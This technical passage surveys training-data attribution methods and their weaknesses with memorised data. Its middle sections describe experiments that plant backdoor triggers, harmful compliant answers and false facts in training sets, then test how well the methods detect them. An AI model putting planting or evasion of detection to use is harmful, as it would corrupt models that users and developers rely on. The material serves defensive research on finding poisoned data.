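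A developer who wants to know what caused a behaviour needs to ask how the model would behave if it were trained without the whole group of similar examples. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes. A model retrained without two of the many circles still predicts circles correctly, because it can learn them from the circles that remain, but a model retrained without a rare star gets that star wrong. The paper uses "untraining" to mean removing the effect of particular examples, and "unlearning" to mean removing a behaviour along with every example that teaches it.

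Influence scores can be nearly right for each example in a group but add up to far less than the effect of removing the whole group. Suppose a linear regression has five identical copies of an example, each with a leverage of 0.198, and a model fitted to the other data misses their target by 10. After training on all the data, the residual on each copy is 0.1. Removing one copy changes the prediction by 0.025, and the influence function estimates 0.020. Removing all five changes the prediction by 9.9, but the five estimates add up to only 0.099. The small residual makes the influence function underestimate the group's effect, as it does for a single memorised example.

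Grouping near-copies before scoring them solves only part of the problem, because the group's score still depends on small final gradients. An alternative is to delete the whole group and retrain, but this requires finding all its members. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it may be impossible to list every training example of a behaviour. If the behaviour survives the deletion, the original model may still have learned it from both the deleted examples and those left behind.

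## Experiments that plant harmful training data

In ordinary training data, nobody knows in advance which examples caused a behaviour. An experimenter can create a known cause by adding examples that teach the model something it would not otherwise do, such as obeying harmful requests or misreading any image that carries a small mark. A useful influence score for that behaviour should rank the added examples first. The test requires one training run with the added examples and another without them, to confirm that they caused the behaviour.

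Planted examples usually resemble one another, so a small influence score for each may be correct, as with other near-copies. But a developer who wants to remove the behaviour has to find the whole group, and scores that rank the group below harmless data don't help them find it.

### Handwritten zeros among frogs and airplanes

Hammoudeh and Lowd deliberately made the task unrealistically easy. They added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and airplanes. They trained 30 small image classifiers on this mixture from different random starts. For each network, they picked a zero from outside the training set and ranked all the training images by their influence on how the network classified it.

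On average, networks trained on the frogs and airplanes alone misclassified zeros 47.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With the 150 zeros added, the networks always classified zeros as airplanes. The planted zeros as a group therefore caused the consistent "airplane" result, but this control doesn't show how much any single zero mattered.

The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve. When someone checks the training images from the top of the ranking down, precision is the share of checked images that are planted, and recall is the share of all planted images found. The area is the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 1. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.015 here, the planted share of the data. This measure is stricter than AUC when planted examples are rare. If a ranking put 150 photographs first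 and the 150 planted zeros next, the AUC would be 0.985, but the area under the precision-recall curve would be only about 0.31.

| Score | Gradients used | Original score | With gradient length divided out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | End of training | 0.029 | 0.215 |
| Representer points | Last layer only, end of training | 0.030 | 0.778 |
| TracIn | Training steps that used the example | 0.140 | 0.617 |
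| TracInCP | All examples at several checkpoints | 0.309 | 0.977 |

The influence function did little better than chance, and the images it ranked highest were frogs. Hammoudeh and Lowd also recorded the losses over at least eight passes through the data. The median loss on the zeros was generally several orders of magnitude below that on the photographs, both during training and at the end, and the ratio of gradient lengths closely followed the ratio of losses. The low-loss penalty arises because training on each zero also lowers the loss on the others, leaving each with a tiny gradient.

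Representer points give the clearest evidence that low loss caused the failure. This method treats everything before the network's last layer as fixed. If $f_i$ and $f_{\text{test}}$ are the inputs to that layer for a training image and the test image, $p_i$ is the probability of the training label and $c$ is the weight decay, the score is

$$\frac{1}{2cn}\,(1-p_i)\, f_i^\top f_{\text{test}}.$$

The corrected version replaces $1-p_i$ with 1, up to a sign, and changes nothing else. This raised the result from 0.030 to 0.778. The finished network still contained enough information to find most of the zeros, but the factor $1-p_i$ prevented the original version from finding them.

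For the full influence function, dividing out the gradient's length raised the result only to 0.215, so gradient length was not the only problem. In later experiments, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that their inverse-Hessian calculation can produce such large values for a few layers that those layers dominate the score. Normalising each layer separately improved the corrected influence function by up to 3.5 times.

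The last two scores in the table use earlier points in training, when the loss on the zeros was sometimes higher. TracIn counts an example only at the steps that used it, so its result depends on when those steps occurred. During the third pass, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude. TracInCP evaluates every example at every saved checkpoint, which removes much of this dependence on timing. The corrected TracInCP, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call GAS, adds up cosines instead of dot products. This also weights the checkpoints more evenly. Without the correction, a few early checkpoints can dominate the sum because the test gradient is longest early in training.

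### What normalising repairs

The normalised influence function replaces the example's gradient with a vector of length 1 in the same direction:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\lVert \nabla L(z)\rVert}.$$

The factor $1-p$ in the cross-entropy gradient cancels whenever $p$ is less than 1, so an example predicted with a probability of 0.99999 counts as much as one predicted with 0.6.

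The gradient's direction may still be a poor guide. With more than two classes, it depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers, and for a confident prediction this division may be mostly noise. If rounding has reduced the gradient to exactly zero, it has no direction. The direction also comes from the finished network, whose internal features may have changed since the example had its main effect on training.

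Normalising a text's whole gradient doesn't change how much each token contributes relative to the others. In the earlier 100-token example, the five uncertain tokens would still account for about 83 per cent of the combined length of the token gradients. If the harmful lesson is in the other 95 tokens, the corrected score can miss it too.

Normalising also discards the size of the effect. In linear regression, the estimated effect of an example on its own prediction is its leverage times its residual. Dividing by the gradient's length cancels the residual, apart from its sign, and leaves the leverage divided by the length of the input. Suppose two examples each have a leverage of 0.99 and their inputs have equal length. A model fitted without the first example misses its target by 10, and a model fitted without the second misses its target by 0.01. Removing the first example moves its prediction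 by 9.9 and removing the second moves its prediction by 0.0099, but their normalised scores are equally large. Normalising can help find memorised examples, but it gives equally high scores to examples that the model would have predicted anyway.

The correction still improved the ranking of training examples on data with nothing planted in it. Hammoudeh and Lowd pretrained a network on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and fine-tuned it on the other two. They chose test images that the fine-tuned networks misclassified 10 to 20 per cent of the time. For each one, they removed the training images with the highest scores and retrained 20 times from the pretrained network. Whatever share of the data they removed, choosing images by a normalised score raised the error rate on the test image at least as much as choosing them by the original score. For influence functions, the advantage narrowed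 as that share grew.

Hammoudeh and Lowd then tried four published attacks on image, speech and text models. Normalising improved the influence function and representer points on all four, usually about tenfold. In the text attack, 50 planted sentences among 67,349 film-review examples made a language model with 125 million parameters misjudge the tone of a chosen phrase. They removed the examples with the highest GAS scores, retrained the model, and repeated this until it judged the phrase correctly. Because the procedure continues until the attack fails, that failure is weak evidence that GAS identifies planted data, but the procedure removed 99.6 per cent of the planted sentences and only 0.02 per cent of the others. An attacker who knows the scoring method can design planted data to score lower.

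### Poisoned images and EK-FAC

In *∆-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested EK-FAC on 18-layer image classifiers. In their main experiments, they altered 125 to 500 of the 50,000 training images. One attack put a small patch in the corner of an image and changed its label, and another did the same with a faint pattern across the whole image. A third, Witches' Brew, made invisible changes and kept the correct labels, to make the classifier mislabel one chosen test image. The defender knew only one affected test image, removed every training image whose score passed a threshold, and retrained.

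The ∆-Influence method computes EK-FAC scores for the affected test image, then for copies of it that are each blurred, rotated or otherwise altered and given a random label. It flags training images whose scores drop sharply for nearly all the copies.

| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC: planted images found | EK-FAC: precision | ∆-Influence: planted images found | ∆-Influence: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
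| CIFAR-10, patch | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |

Retraining without the images that EK-FAC flagged cut the attack's success rate below 5 per cent in three of the six cases. Retraining without those that ∆-Influence flagged did so in all six. EK-FAC's precision was low, so it did little to narrow the search. In the first row, it must have flagged about 12,000 images to find some 335 planted ones. Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, its precision was below the 1 per cent that random choice would give.

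Small training gradients are not an obvious explanation, because ∆-Influence uses the same ones. Its change in score for a training image $z_i$ is

$$\left(\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}) - \nabla L(z'_{\text{test}})\right)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i),$$

where $z'_{\text{test}}$ is the altered copy. Only the test side differs from an ordinary influence score. In the case that Li and colleagues plot, the score of every planted image fell under each alteration, while the clean images showed no clear trend. The gradients of the planted images were therefore still large enough to stand out.

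The weakness was more likely in the test image's gradient. The attack made the network confident in the wrong answer, so the loss on that answer is small and the direction of its gradient may be unreliable. A random label that the network rejects gives a much larger gradient. Changing only the label found at least as many planted images as EK-FAC in every case, and changing only the picture found fewer. A low-loss penalty can therefore come from the prediction being traced, and normalising the training gradients does not correct it.

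The Witches' Brew results also show that the share of planted images a method finds is an imperfect test of that method. On CIFAR-10, retraining without the images that ∆-Influence flagged stopped the attack, although they included only 19.4 per cent of the planted images. Retraining without the other 80.6 per cent left the attack fully effective. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the planted images make the attack work. Judging by the reported precision, the flagged set apparently also included nearly 3,000 clean images, and removing those may have helped stop the attack. Even so, a method that misses most of the planted images may still have found the ones that matter.

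EK-FAC did better on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in which the attackers altered a greater share of the training images. It found 99.1 per cent of the patched images, and retraining removed the effect. But it also flagged many clean images, and accuracy after retraining was 68.7 per cent, compared with 79.7 per cent with ∆-Influence.

### Harmful answers, triggers and false facts

In earlier work, Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence scores on Llama 2 and Mistral often picked harmless examples. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), they mixed 250 harmful requests and compliant answers with 4,750 ordinary instructions, then fine-tuned three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the mixture for three passes. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The fine-tuned models complied with at least 99 per cent of new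 harmful requests, compared with 0.5 to 11 per cent after fine-tuning on harmless data alone. This is an easier case than emergent misalignment because the planted answers directly demonstrate the behaviour.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues planted a trigger, so that whenever an instruction began with "TY", the answer contained an insult. In two more experiments, they planted 100 false statements among 900 ordinary examples, replacing silver with sodium or Canada with Korea. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve as a range across the three models. They computed this area from only the top of each ranking.

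| Planted data | Influence function | TracIn | TracIn, gradients normalised | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.09–0.22 | 0.12–0.26 | 0.33–0.59 | 1.00 |
| Trigger and insult | 0.04–0.06 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.05–0.08 | 1.00 |
| Silver to sodium | 0.52–0.66 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.34–0.47 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Canada to Korea | 0.41–0.64 | 0.54–0.74 | 0.45–0.62 | 0.93–0.96 |

Normalising helped a great deal with the harmful answers, hardly at all with the trigger, and made the results worse for both kinds of false fact. A low-loss penalty on the planted examples can't explain all of this. Li and colleagues attribute it to the length of the answers. They average each example's gradient over its tokens, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, so longer answers tend to have smaller average gradients. If the token gradients were equally large and pointed in unrelated directions,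 the average over 400 tokens would be a quarter as large as the average over 25.

The explanation that the dot product favours short examples fits the results for the false facts. The planted examples that Li and colleagues print are single sentences, while many of the ordinary answers are longer. The dot product would therefore have favoured the planted examples, and normalising removed that advantage. Harmful answers tend to be longer, so normalising would have removed a disadvantage instead.

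Dividing out the length made little difference in the trigger experiment, so that experiment failed for another reason. Li and colleagues point out that the planted and ordinary examples were almost the same apart from the trigger and the insult. Low loss could still have contributed within each answer. The same insult appears in 250 examples, so the model may have learned to assign high probability to most of its words, in which case the rest of the answer would determine the direction of the gradient.

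RepT, Li and colleagues' own method, does not use parameter gradients. It joins the model's activations at the last token of the prompt to the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer. It then compares training and test examples by the cosine of these combined vectors, which worked better than either part alone. But the activations represent the prompt, and in these tests the planted prompts share a subject or a trigger with the test prompts, so resemblance alone can produce a high score. They did not retrain the model without the examples RepT found, so its near-perfect retrieval does not measure how removing those examples would change the model.

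### Unsafe chats and the DATE-LM benchmark

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, made the planted data much rarer. They added 66 to 97 unsafe exchanges from one of three collections to 10,000 ordinary chats, and used LoRA to fine-tune models of 1 to 8 billion parameters for five passes over the combined data. They scored the training examples against 10 to 30 other unsafe exchanges. The design follows earlier work by Pan and others on filtering unsafe data by attribution. In the harder version, the ordinary data also contained 66 to 121 safe answers, such as refusals, in a similar style to the unsafe data. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the three collections.

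| Model | Dot product | Cosine | Similar activations | Dot product, harder version | Cosine, harder version | Similar activations, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.522 | 0.584 | 0.672 | 0.326 | 0.466 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.550 | 0.686 | 0.759 | 0.302 | 0.510 | 0.597 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.371 | 0.567 | 0.989 | 0.234 | 0.442 | 0.585 |

Cosine beat the dot product on average for every model, which is consistent with small gradients hiding unsafe examples. However, the results varied between collections. On JailbreakBench, even the dot product found the planted examples almost perfectly in both smaller models, scoring 0.999 and 1.000. On ToxicChat, the dot product beat cosine by 0.470 to 0.280 in the largest model. Jiao and colleagues could run EK-FAC only on the smaller models, where it did slightly better than the plain dot product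 in the easier version and worse than cosine on average.

Adding the safe answers also made cosine similarity perform worse. Cosine similarity ignores gradient length, so length doesn't explain this part of the problem. A refusal and a compliant answer to similar requests share much of their vocabulary and subject, and the scores often failed to separate them. Wildguard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. A developer who only wants to remove openly harmful text may do better with such a classifier, although it can't identify which harmful texts caused a behaviour.

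Jiao and colleagues also tested whether filtering made the models safer. They used LESS, which compares gradients by cosine after adjusting them for the optimiser's step sizes, to remove the 30 highest-scoring examples, and then retrained. This is the share of fully unsafe answers on one collection, XSTest-response:

| Model | With planted data | After removing the top 30 | Without any planted data |
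|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 74% | 58% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 68% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 86% | 72% | 62% |

The last column shows that the models often gave unsafe answers without the planted data, so the control is much weaker than the one with handwritten zeros. Filtering lowered the rate of unsafe answers in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection. For Pythia on JailbreakBench, the rate rose from 38.7 to 42.0 per cent, although LESS had ranked the planted examples almost perfectly. The filter removed only 30 of the 70 planted examples, and training on the other 40 could still produce the behaviour. These figures average over five sets of generated answers, not over repeated training runs, so small differences may be noise.

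### Tracing the model's own answer

In the main DATE-LM tests, the traced answers came from the collections of unsafe data. A developer investigating an incident would more naturally trace what the model itself wrote. Jiao and colleagues tried this with Pythia, using answers that a judge had given the highest harm rating. Cosine's score fell from 0.647 to 0.006 on XSTest-response and from 1.000 to 0.003 on JailbreakBench, no better than random order. On ToxicChat, the score was already low and fell from 0.106 to 0.097.

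The training examples and their gradients were the same in both tests, so low loss on the planted data can't account for the collapse. Jiao and colleagues attribute it to noisy gradients from the model's own answers, as earlier work had also suggested. There is a mathematical reason to expect such noise. If one samples answers $y$ from the model's own probabilities $p(y)$ and keeps the harmful ones, then on average

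$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p(y) \mid y \text{ is harmful}\right] = \nabla \log P(\text{harmful}),$$

where $P(\text{harmful})$ is the total probability of a harmful answer. The right-hand side is what the developer wants to trace. The gradient of a single answer also reflects its exact wording, and those contributions cancel only over many samples. If the model almost always answers harmfully, $P(\text{harmful})$ is close to 1 and its gradient is typically small, so the wording can swamp it. Cosine doesn't help, because it rescales the noise along with the signal. The model's answers may also have differed in style from the planted ones, which would lower the scores for a different reason.

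### Low loss and other causes

Few of the experiments measured how well the models had fitted the planted examples, so for most of them it is unclear how much of the failure is due to low loss.

| Experiment | Source of the gradients | Passes through the data | Loss on planted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammoudeh and Lowd, zeros | Final model, or several moments in training | At least 8 | Reported, far below that on clean data |
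| ∆-Influence | Final model | Not stated | Not reported |
| RepT | Not stated, apparently the fine-tuned model | 3 | Not reported |
| DATE-LM | Final model | 5 | Not reported |

In the experiment with handwritten zeros, low loss was the main cause of failure for representer points and one of several causes for the full influence function. The evidence for the language models is indirect, because normalising removes every difference in gradient length, whether it comes from low loss, long answers or how strongly the parameters affect the output. So the gain from normalising can't be attributed to low loss alone, and there was no gain on the false facts. The confusion with refusals and the collapse on the model's own answers remained after normalising, so they depend on the direction of the gradients.

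The planted chats in DATE-LM may not have had an especially low loss. Five passes with a small learning rate raised the share of unsafe answers on XSTest-response by only 12 to 24 percentage points, which does not suggest thorough memorisation. One could test this directly by saving the model after each pass, recording the probability of every token in the planted answers, and comparing ordinary scores with scores that leave out the factor $1-p$ for each token. If low loss is the main problem, the gap between the two sets of scores should widen as the planted answers become more predictable, even among answers of the same length.

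## What gradients from before or during training measure

A memorised example's gradient is large early in training and tiny at the end, so one remedy is to compute it on an earlier checkpoint, or even on the base model. This prevents the example's low final loss from shrinking its score, but the score then measures something different from the influence function.

### The first step of training

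Suppose the base model has parameters $\theta_0$ and takes one step of gradient descent on example $z$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, so the parameters change by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta_0)$. The loss on a traced answer $z'$ then changes by approximately

$$L(z',\theta_1) - L(z',\theta_0) \;\approx\; -\eta\,\nabla L(z',\theta_0)^\top\,\nabla L(z,\theta_0).$$

The dot product of the base model's gradients on $z$ and $z'$ predicts how much one small training step on $z$ would lower the loss on $z'$. This prediction becomes less reliable over the many steps of real training.

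One reason is that the gradient shrinks as the model learns. In the earlier one-weight model, without weight decay, the first gradient is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, repeating that first step 100 times would raise the log-odds from 0 to 50, but 100 actual steps raise them only to about 4.6.

The other training examples cause a more serious problem, because they can change the ranking. Take the earlier pair of training examples with a similarity of 0.9, and start the model with both predictions at 0. The first target is 10, and the second is either 10 or 0. The table compares the effect of removing the first example with the dot product of its gradient with itself at different times:

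| Quantity for the first example | Both targets 10 | Targets 10 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in its loss if it is removed | 0.5 | 50 |
| Dot product before training | 100 | 100 |
| Dot products added up over training, times the learning rate | 26 | 157 |
| Dot product after training | 0 | 0 |

When both targets are 10, the second example teaches the model almost everything the first does, so removing the first changes little. The base-model gradient can't reflect this because the model has not yet learned from either example, and the final gradient can't reflect it either. During training, however, an example that disagrees with its neighbour keeps a large gradient for longer, so the sum puts the two cases in the right order. The sum is still a poor estimate of the removal effect, giving 26 when the actual effect is 0.5 and 157 when it is 50.

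This calculation holds the similarities between examples fixed, but in a deep network they can change because training changes the network's internal features. Two texts whose gradients point the same way in the base model may push the parameters in different directions later in training.

The choice of gradients also determines what a developer must have saved:

| Source of the gradients | What the developer needs | What the score reflects |
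|---|---|---|
| Base model | The starting parameters | One small step from the start |
| Model after a brief warm-up | An early checkpoint, or the means to run a short training run | A small step once the model has begun to adapt |
| Many checkpoints | Several copies of the parameters, and the learning rates | Steps throughout the run, added together |
| Final model | The final parameters | One more small step, or a small change in the example's weight |

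### TracIn

Earlier experiments used TracIn to find planted data, and its checkpoint version ranked handwritten zeros far better than the influence function did. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from an ideal version of the method, which assumes that training uses one example at a time. Each step then slightly changes the loss on a chosen test example. The influence of a training example is the total fall in that loss over the steps that used it, so the influences of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the loss over training.

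In the two-example calculation, the loss on the first example falls from 50 to 0. If both targets are 10, the first example gets credit for 26 of that drop and the second for 24. If the targets are 10 and 0, the first gets 157 and the second gets $-107$, because training on the second moves the first example's prediction away from 10.

Measuring the test loss at every step is impractical, since a developer rarely knows during training which answers will need explaining. The practical version works as follows:

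1. Save checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ during training.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of the training example and the gradient of the test example.
3. Take their dot product and multiply it by the learning rate $\eta_i$ at that point.
4. Add up the results.

In symbols,

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)^\top\,\nabla L(z',\theta_i).$$

Each term is the one-step prediction described earlier, made at a different point in training. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss over single steps. The checkpoint version also assumes that one gradient can represent all the training since the last checkpoint.

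Checkpoints are most informative when the loss is falling quickly. The method divides up the fall in loss, so there is little to divide when the loss barely changes, and the gradients are also small then. In the digit network, checkpoints chosen for large falls in loss matched the step-by-step scores better than the same number of evenly spaced ones. A single checkpoint from the middle of training also matched them better than the last checkpoint did.

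A test on CIFAR-10 photographs shows that this helps with memorised examples. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10 per cent of the training images wrong labels and trained a 56-layer network to 99.6 per cent accuracy on its training data, so it must have learned at least 96 per cent of the wrong labels. They then ranked the images by self-influence. The first 20 per cent of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for the influence function. Both methods used only the last layer, so the number of parameters analysed does not explain the difference.

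Different checkpoints also revealed different labelling mistakes. The 30th revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, and the 150th revealed more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

TracIn sums an example's estimated effects during training instead of estimating what would happen without the example. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as an advantage when the data contain near-copies, because removing any one of them has little effect. A developer looking for every source of a behaviour might agree. But the sum also treats the effect of an early update as if it lasted unchanged to the end of training.

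### Approximate unrolling

Unrolling follows each update through the rest of training. It multiplies the resulting parameter change by $I-\eta H$ at every later step, the same rule that Schioppa and colleagues used to study how training runs diverge. With a learning rate of 0.01, 0.004 per cent of an early change remains after 1,000 steps in a direction with a curvature of 1, compared with 99 per cent in a direction with a curvature of 0.001.

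Exact unrolling needs a record of every step, and the largest model anyone had applied it to by 2024 had about 300,000 parameters, according to Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. It estimates these averages from a handful of checkpoints. For a segment of $K$ steps, a gradient component in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ contributes, up to a constant,

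$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

to the parameters at the end of the segment. The method then carries that contribution through the later segments, which erase most of it in directions of high curvature and keep it where the loss is flat.

The expression behaves much like $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, which is the damped inverse Hessian. A damped influence function is therefore roughly this method with one segment, and the damping represents the length of training. For 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, $\lambda$ is 0.1.

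Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters. They retrained each model at least five times on each of 100 random halves of the data, then compared the outputs with the summed scores of the examples in that half. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE predicted the outcomes better than TracIn, TRAK and an EK-FAC influence function on every task. With scores averaged over ten runs, it did best on every task except CIFAR-10. It was also better at finding examples whose removal made the retrained model misclassify a chosen test image. Its advantage was largest for models whose training was stopped early or that were trained on two datasets in turn.

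The second case resembles fine-tuning, and SOURCE can separate the effect of the first dataset from that of the second. SOURCE multiplies the computation needed for an influence function by the number of checkpoints. A variant that averages the parameters within each segment multiplies it only by the number of segments.

However, unrolling a small change in an example's weight does not solve the extrapolation problem. Suppose a model trains on the two examples with targets of 10 and 0 for many passes, with a learning rate of 0.01. After 1,000 passes, exact unrolling estimates that removing the first example would change its prediction by 1.9, but the true change is 8.2. After 10,000 passes, the estimate is 0.001 and the true change is 10. A model trained with slightly less weight on the example would still learn its target eventually, so the estimated effect approaches zero. Bae and colleagues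 note that SOURCE approximately matches influence functions when training converges on a fixed objective. Its good results on random halves of the data mostly concern typical examples, as do the damping tests described earlier.

### Data value embedding

Extrapolation matters much less when training uses each example only once, as is common in pretraining. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, define influence as the effect of removing an example from one particular step while leaving every other step in place. If the example appears at step $s$ and training ends after $T$ steps, the estimated rise in the loss on $z'$ is

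$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(z',\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

The last factor is the example's gradient just before the model trained on it, so that update has not yet shrunk it. The product in the middle carries the update's effect through the later training steps. In linear regression with a single pass, replacing the first gradient with the gradient of any prediction makes the formula give the exact change in that prediction. With several passes, removing an example from one step leaves its other appearances in place, and the model can learn the same thing from those.

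The part of the formula that does not depend on $z'$ is the example's data value embedding. Once a developer has computed this embedding for every training example, tracing a new answer takes one dot product per example. The gradient of the traced answer still comes from the final model, so it can be small or noisy if the model is very confident.

Storing a full gradient for every example at every step would require millions of vectors, each as large as the model. Wang and colleagues therefore save compressed gradient information during training and calculate the embeddings backwards from the last step. Each embedding starts as the example's own update, and the method then subtracts a share for every later example with a similar gradient. An early text about quantum computing therefore loses more influence when many later texts cover the same subject than when few do, a difference the base-model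 gradient can't capture.

In a model with 410 million parameters trained on ordinary text, average influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. Wang and colleagues tested whether they could use this pattern to save computation by choosing better training batches only at certain times. Selecting batches only in the early and late periods, which made up less than half of the run, worked about as well as selecting throughout. Selecting only in the first 4 per cent of the run gave about half of the improvement. These results support the average pattern, but they aren't a test of the scores of individual examples.

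### LESS and the effect of a warm-up

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) chooses data for a future training run, so it can't use gradients from the end of that run, which would depend on the data it had chosen. It avoids this circularity by first training the base model with LoRA on a random 5 per cent of the available instructions for four passes, saving a checkpoint after each pass.

At every checkpoint, LESS compares the average gradient of a few examples of the desired skill with the update each candidate instruction would cause. It uses cosine similarity because dot products strongly favoured short answers. In place of the candidate's raw gradient, it uses the update that would be made by Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, which rescales each parameter's step according to past gradients. LESS then adds up the cosines, weighted by learning rate, and selects the top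 5 per cent of the instructions.

To see whether the warm-up matters, Xia and colleagues also selected data with gradients from the untouched base model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The table gives average scores on three benchmarks after training on the selected data:

| How the training data were selected | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 46.0 |
| Base-model gradients | 46.2 |
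| One checkpoint from the warm-up | 47.8 |
| Four checkpoints, warm-up on 5% of the data | 49.3 |
| Warm-up on all the data | 50.5 |
| Warm-up on all the data, without the Adam adjustment | 49.7 |

Selecting data with base-model gradients was hardly better than selecting it at random. That run had to use raw gradients, because the base model came without a record of Adam's past gradients, but the last two rows suggest that this accounts for less than a point of the difference. The number of checkpoints accounts for more, since a single warm-up checkpoint gave only 47.8. A chat version of Llama 2, already tuned on other instructions, also scored 46.2, so the benefit seems to come from training on the data in question rather than from instruction tuning in general.

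Xia and colleagues infer that gradients change substantially at the start of instruction tuning and much less afterwards. LoRA may contribute to the early change. It adds the product of two small matrices to a layer's weights, and one of them normally starts at zero, so the gradient for the other is exactly zero until training begins.

These results concern which data would teach a skill, not which data caused a behaviour a model already has. A developer investigating a finished model could use an early checkpoint from the actual run instead of running a separate warm-up. Saving one takes little space with LoRA, because the added parameters are less than 2 per cent of this model's size.

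### Influence that changes sign

An example's influence can reverse during training as well as shrink. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer linear network to list the properties of animals and plants. It learned broad categories first and finer ones later. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn "sparrow". Once it began to separate mammals from birds, the same example made "sparrow" harder to learn.

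They measured this with Bayesian influence functions, which Luo and colleagues also used, and with a formula for this simple network. They saw a similar pattern when they retrained the network without "dog" and recorded the other losses throughout training. When they removed examples only for short periods, removal had the largest effect while the estimated influence was at its peak, which is good evidence that the estimates had the timing right. In language models, they found that influence between tokens with structural roles, such as brackets and repeated sequences, changed suddenly at known stages of learning.

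If such reversals also occur in fine-tuning, a score computed from the base model could have the wrong sign for the rest of the run after a reversal, even if the gradient is large and has little noise. A sum over checkpoints would include the periods before and after the reversal, but their opposite effects could cancel.

### Early and late checkpoints in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small stages, and researchers who trace their outputs to training images disagree about which checkpoint to use. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. They warn that gradients fluctuate very early in training and contain little information near convergence. This practical advice does not come from a measured comparison. They also observe that a few images with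 very large gradients at one checkpoint can dominate the whole TracIn sum, a problem that normalising reduces.

By contrast, *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) reports that its method predicted the outcomes of retraining best when it used the final checkpoint. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) found that its method, D-TRAK, was insensitive to the choice of checkpoint.

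The design of D-TRAK suggests a reason. A diffusion model's training loss is the squared difference between the noise it predicts and the actual noise, so the gradient contains the prediction error as a factor and shrinks as the error does. One version of D-TRAK removes that factor by using the squared size of the predicted noise instead. On photographs from two CIFAR-10 classes, this raised the rank correlation with retrained models from 0.22 to 0.32 for held-out images and from 0.15 to 0.24 for generated ones. Zheng and colleagues call the choice theoretically unjustified and do not claim to know why it works. Small errors may not be why the ordinary loss did worse, because noise is random and a diffusion model can rarely predict it exactly. Still, the late checkpoints evidently contained useful information that the gradient of the ordinary loss did not capture well.

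### Loss differences instead of gradients

A developer who has saved checkpoints can also measure how the loss on an example changed between them, without computing a gradient. Kokhlikyan, Chaudhuri and Mahloujifar (2025), in *Z0-Inf*, argue that for large models this is more accurate than using gradients. TracIn relies on the gradient at one checkpoint to predict the change in loss by the next. The researchers compared the predicted and actual changes across models of different sizes and found weaker agreement in larger models.

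Their zeroth-order estimate, so called because it uses no derivatives, replaces the gradient at checkpoint $\theta_i$ with

$$\frac{L(z,\theta_{i+1})-L(z,\theta_i)}{\lVert\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i\rVert^2}\,(\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i).$$

The method uses the smallest vector that exactly reproduces the observed change in loss. It computes these vectors for the training example and the traced answer, averages them over nearby checkpoints, and adds up their dot products as TracIn does. A simpler version for self-influence is the variance of the example's loss across checkpoints. An example whose loss fell from high to almost zero therefore gets a high score, even if its final gradient is zero.

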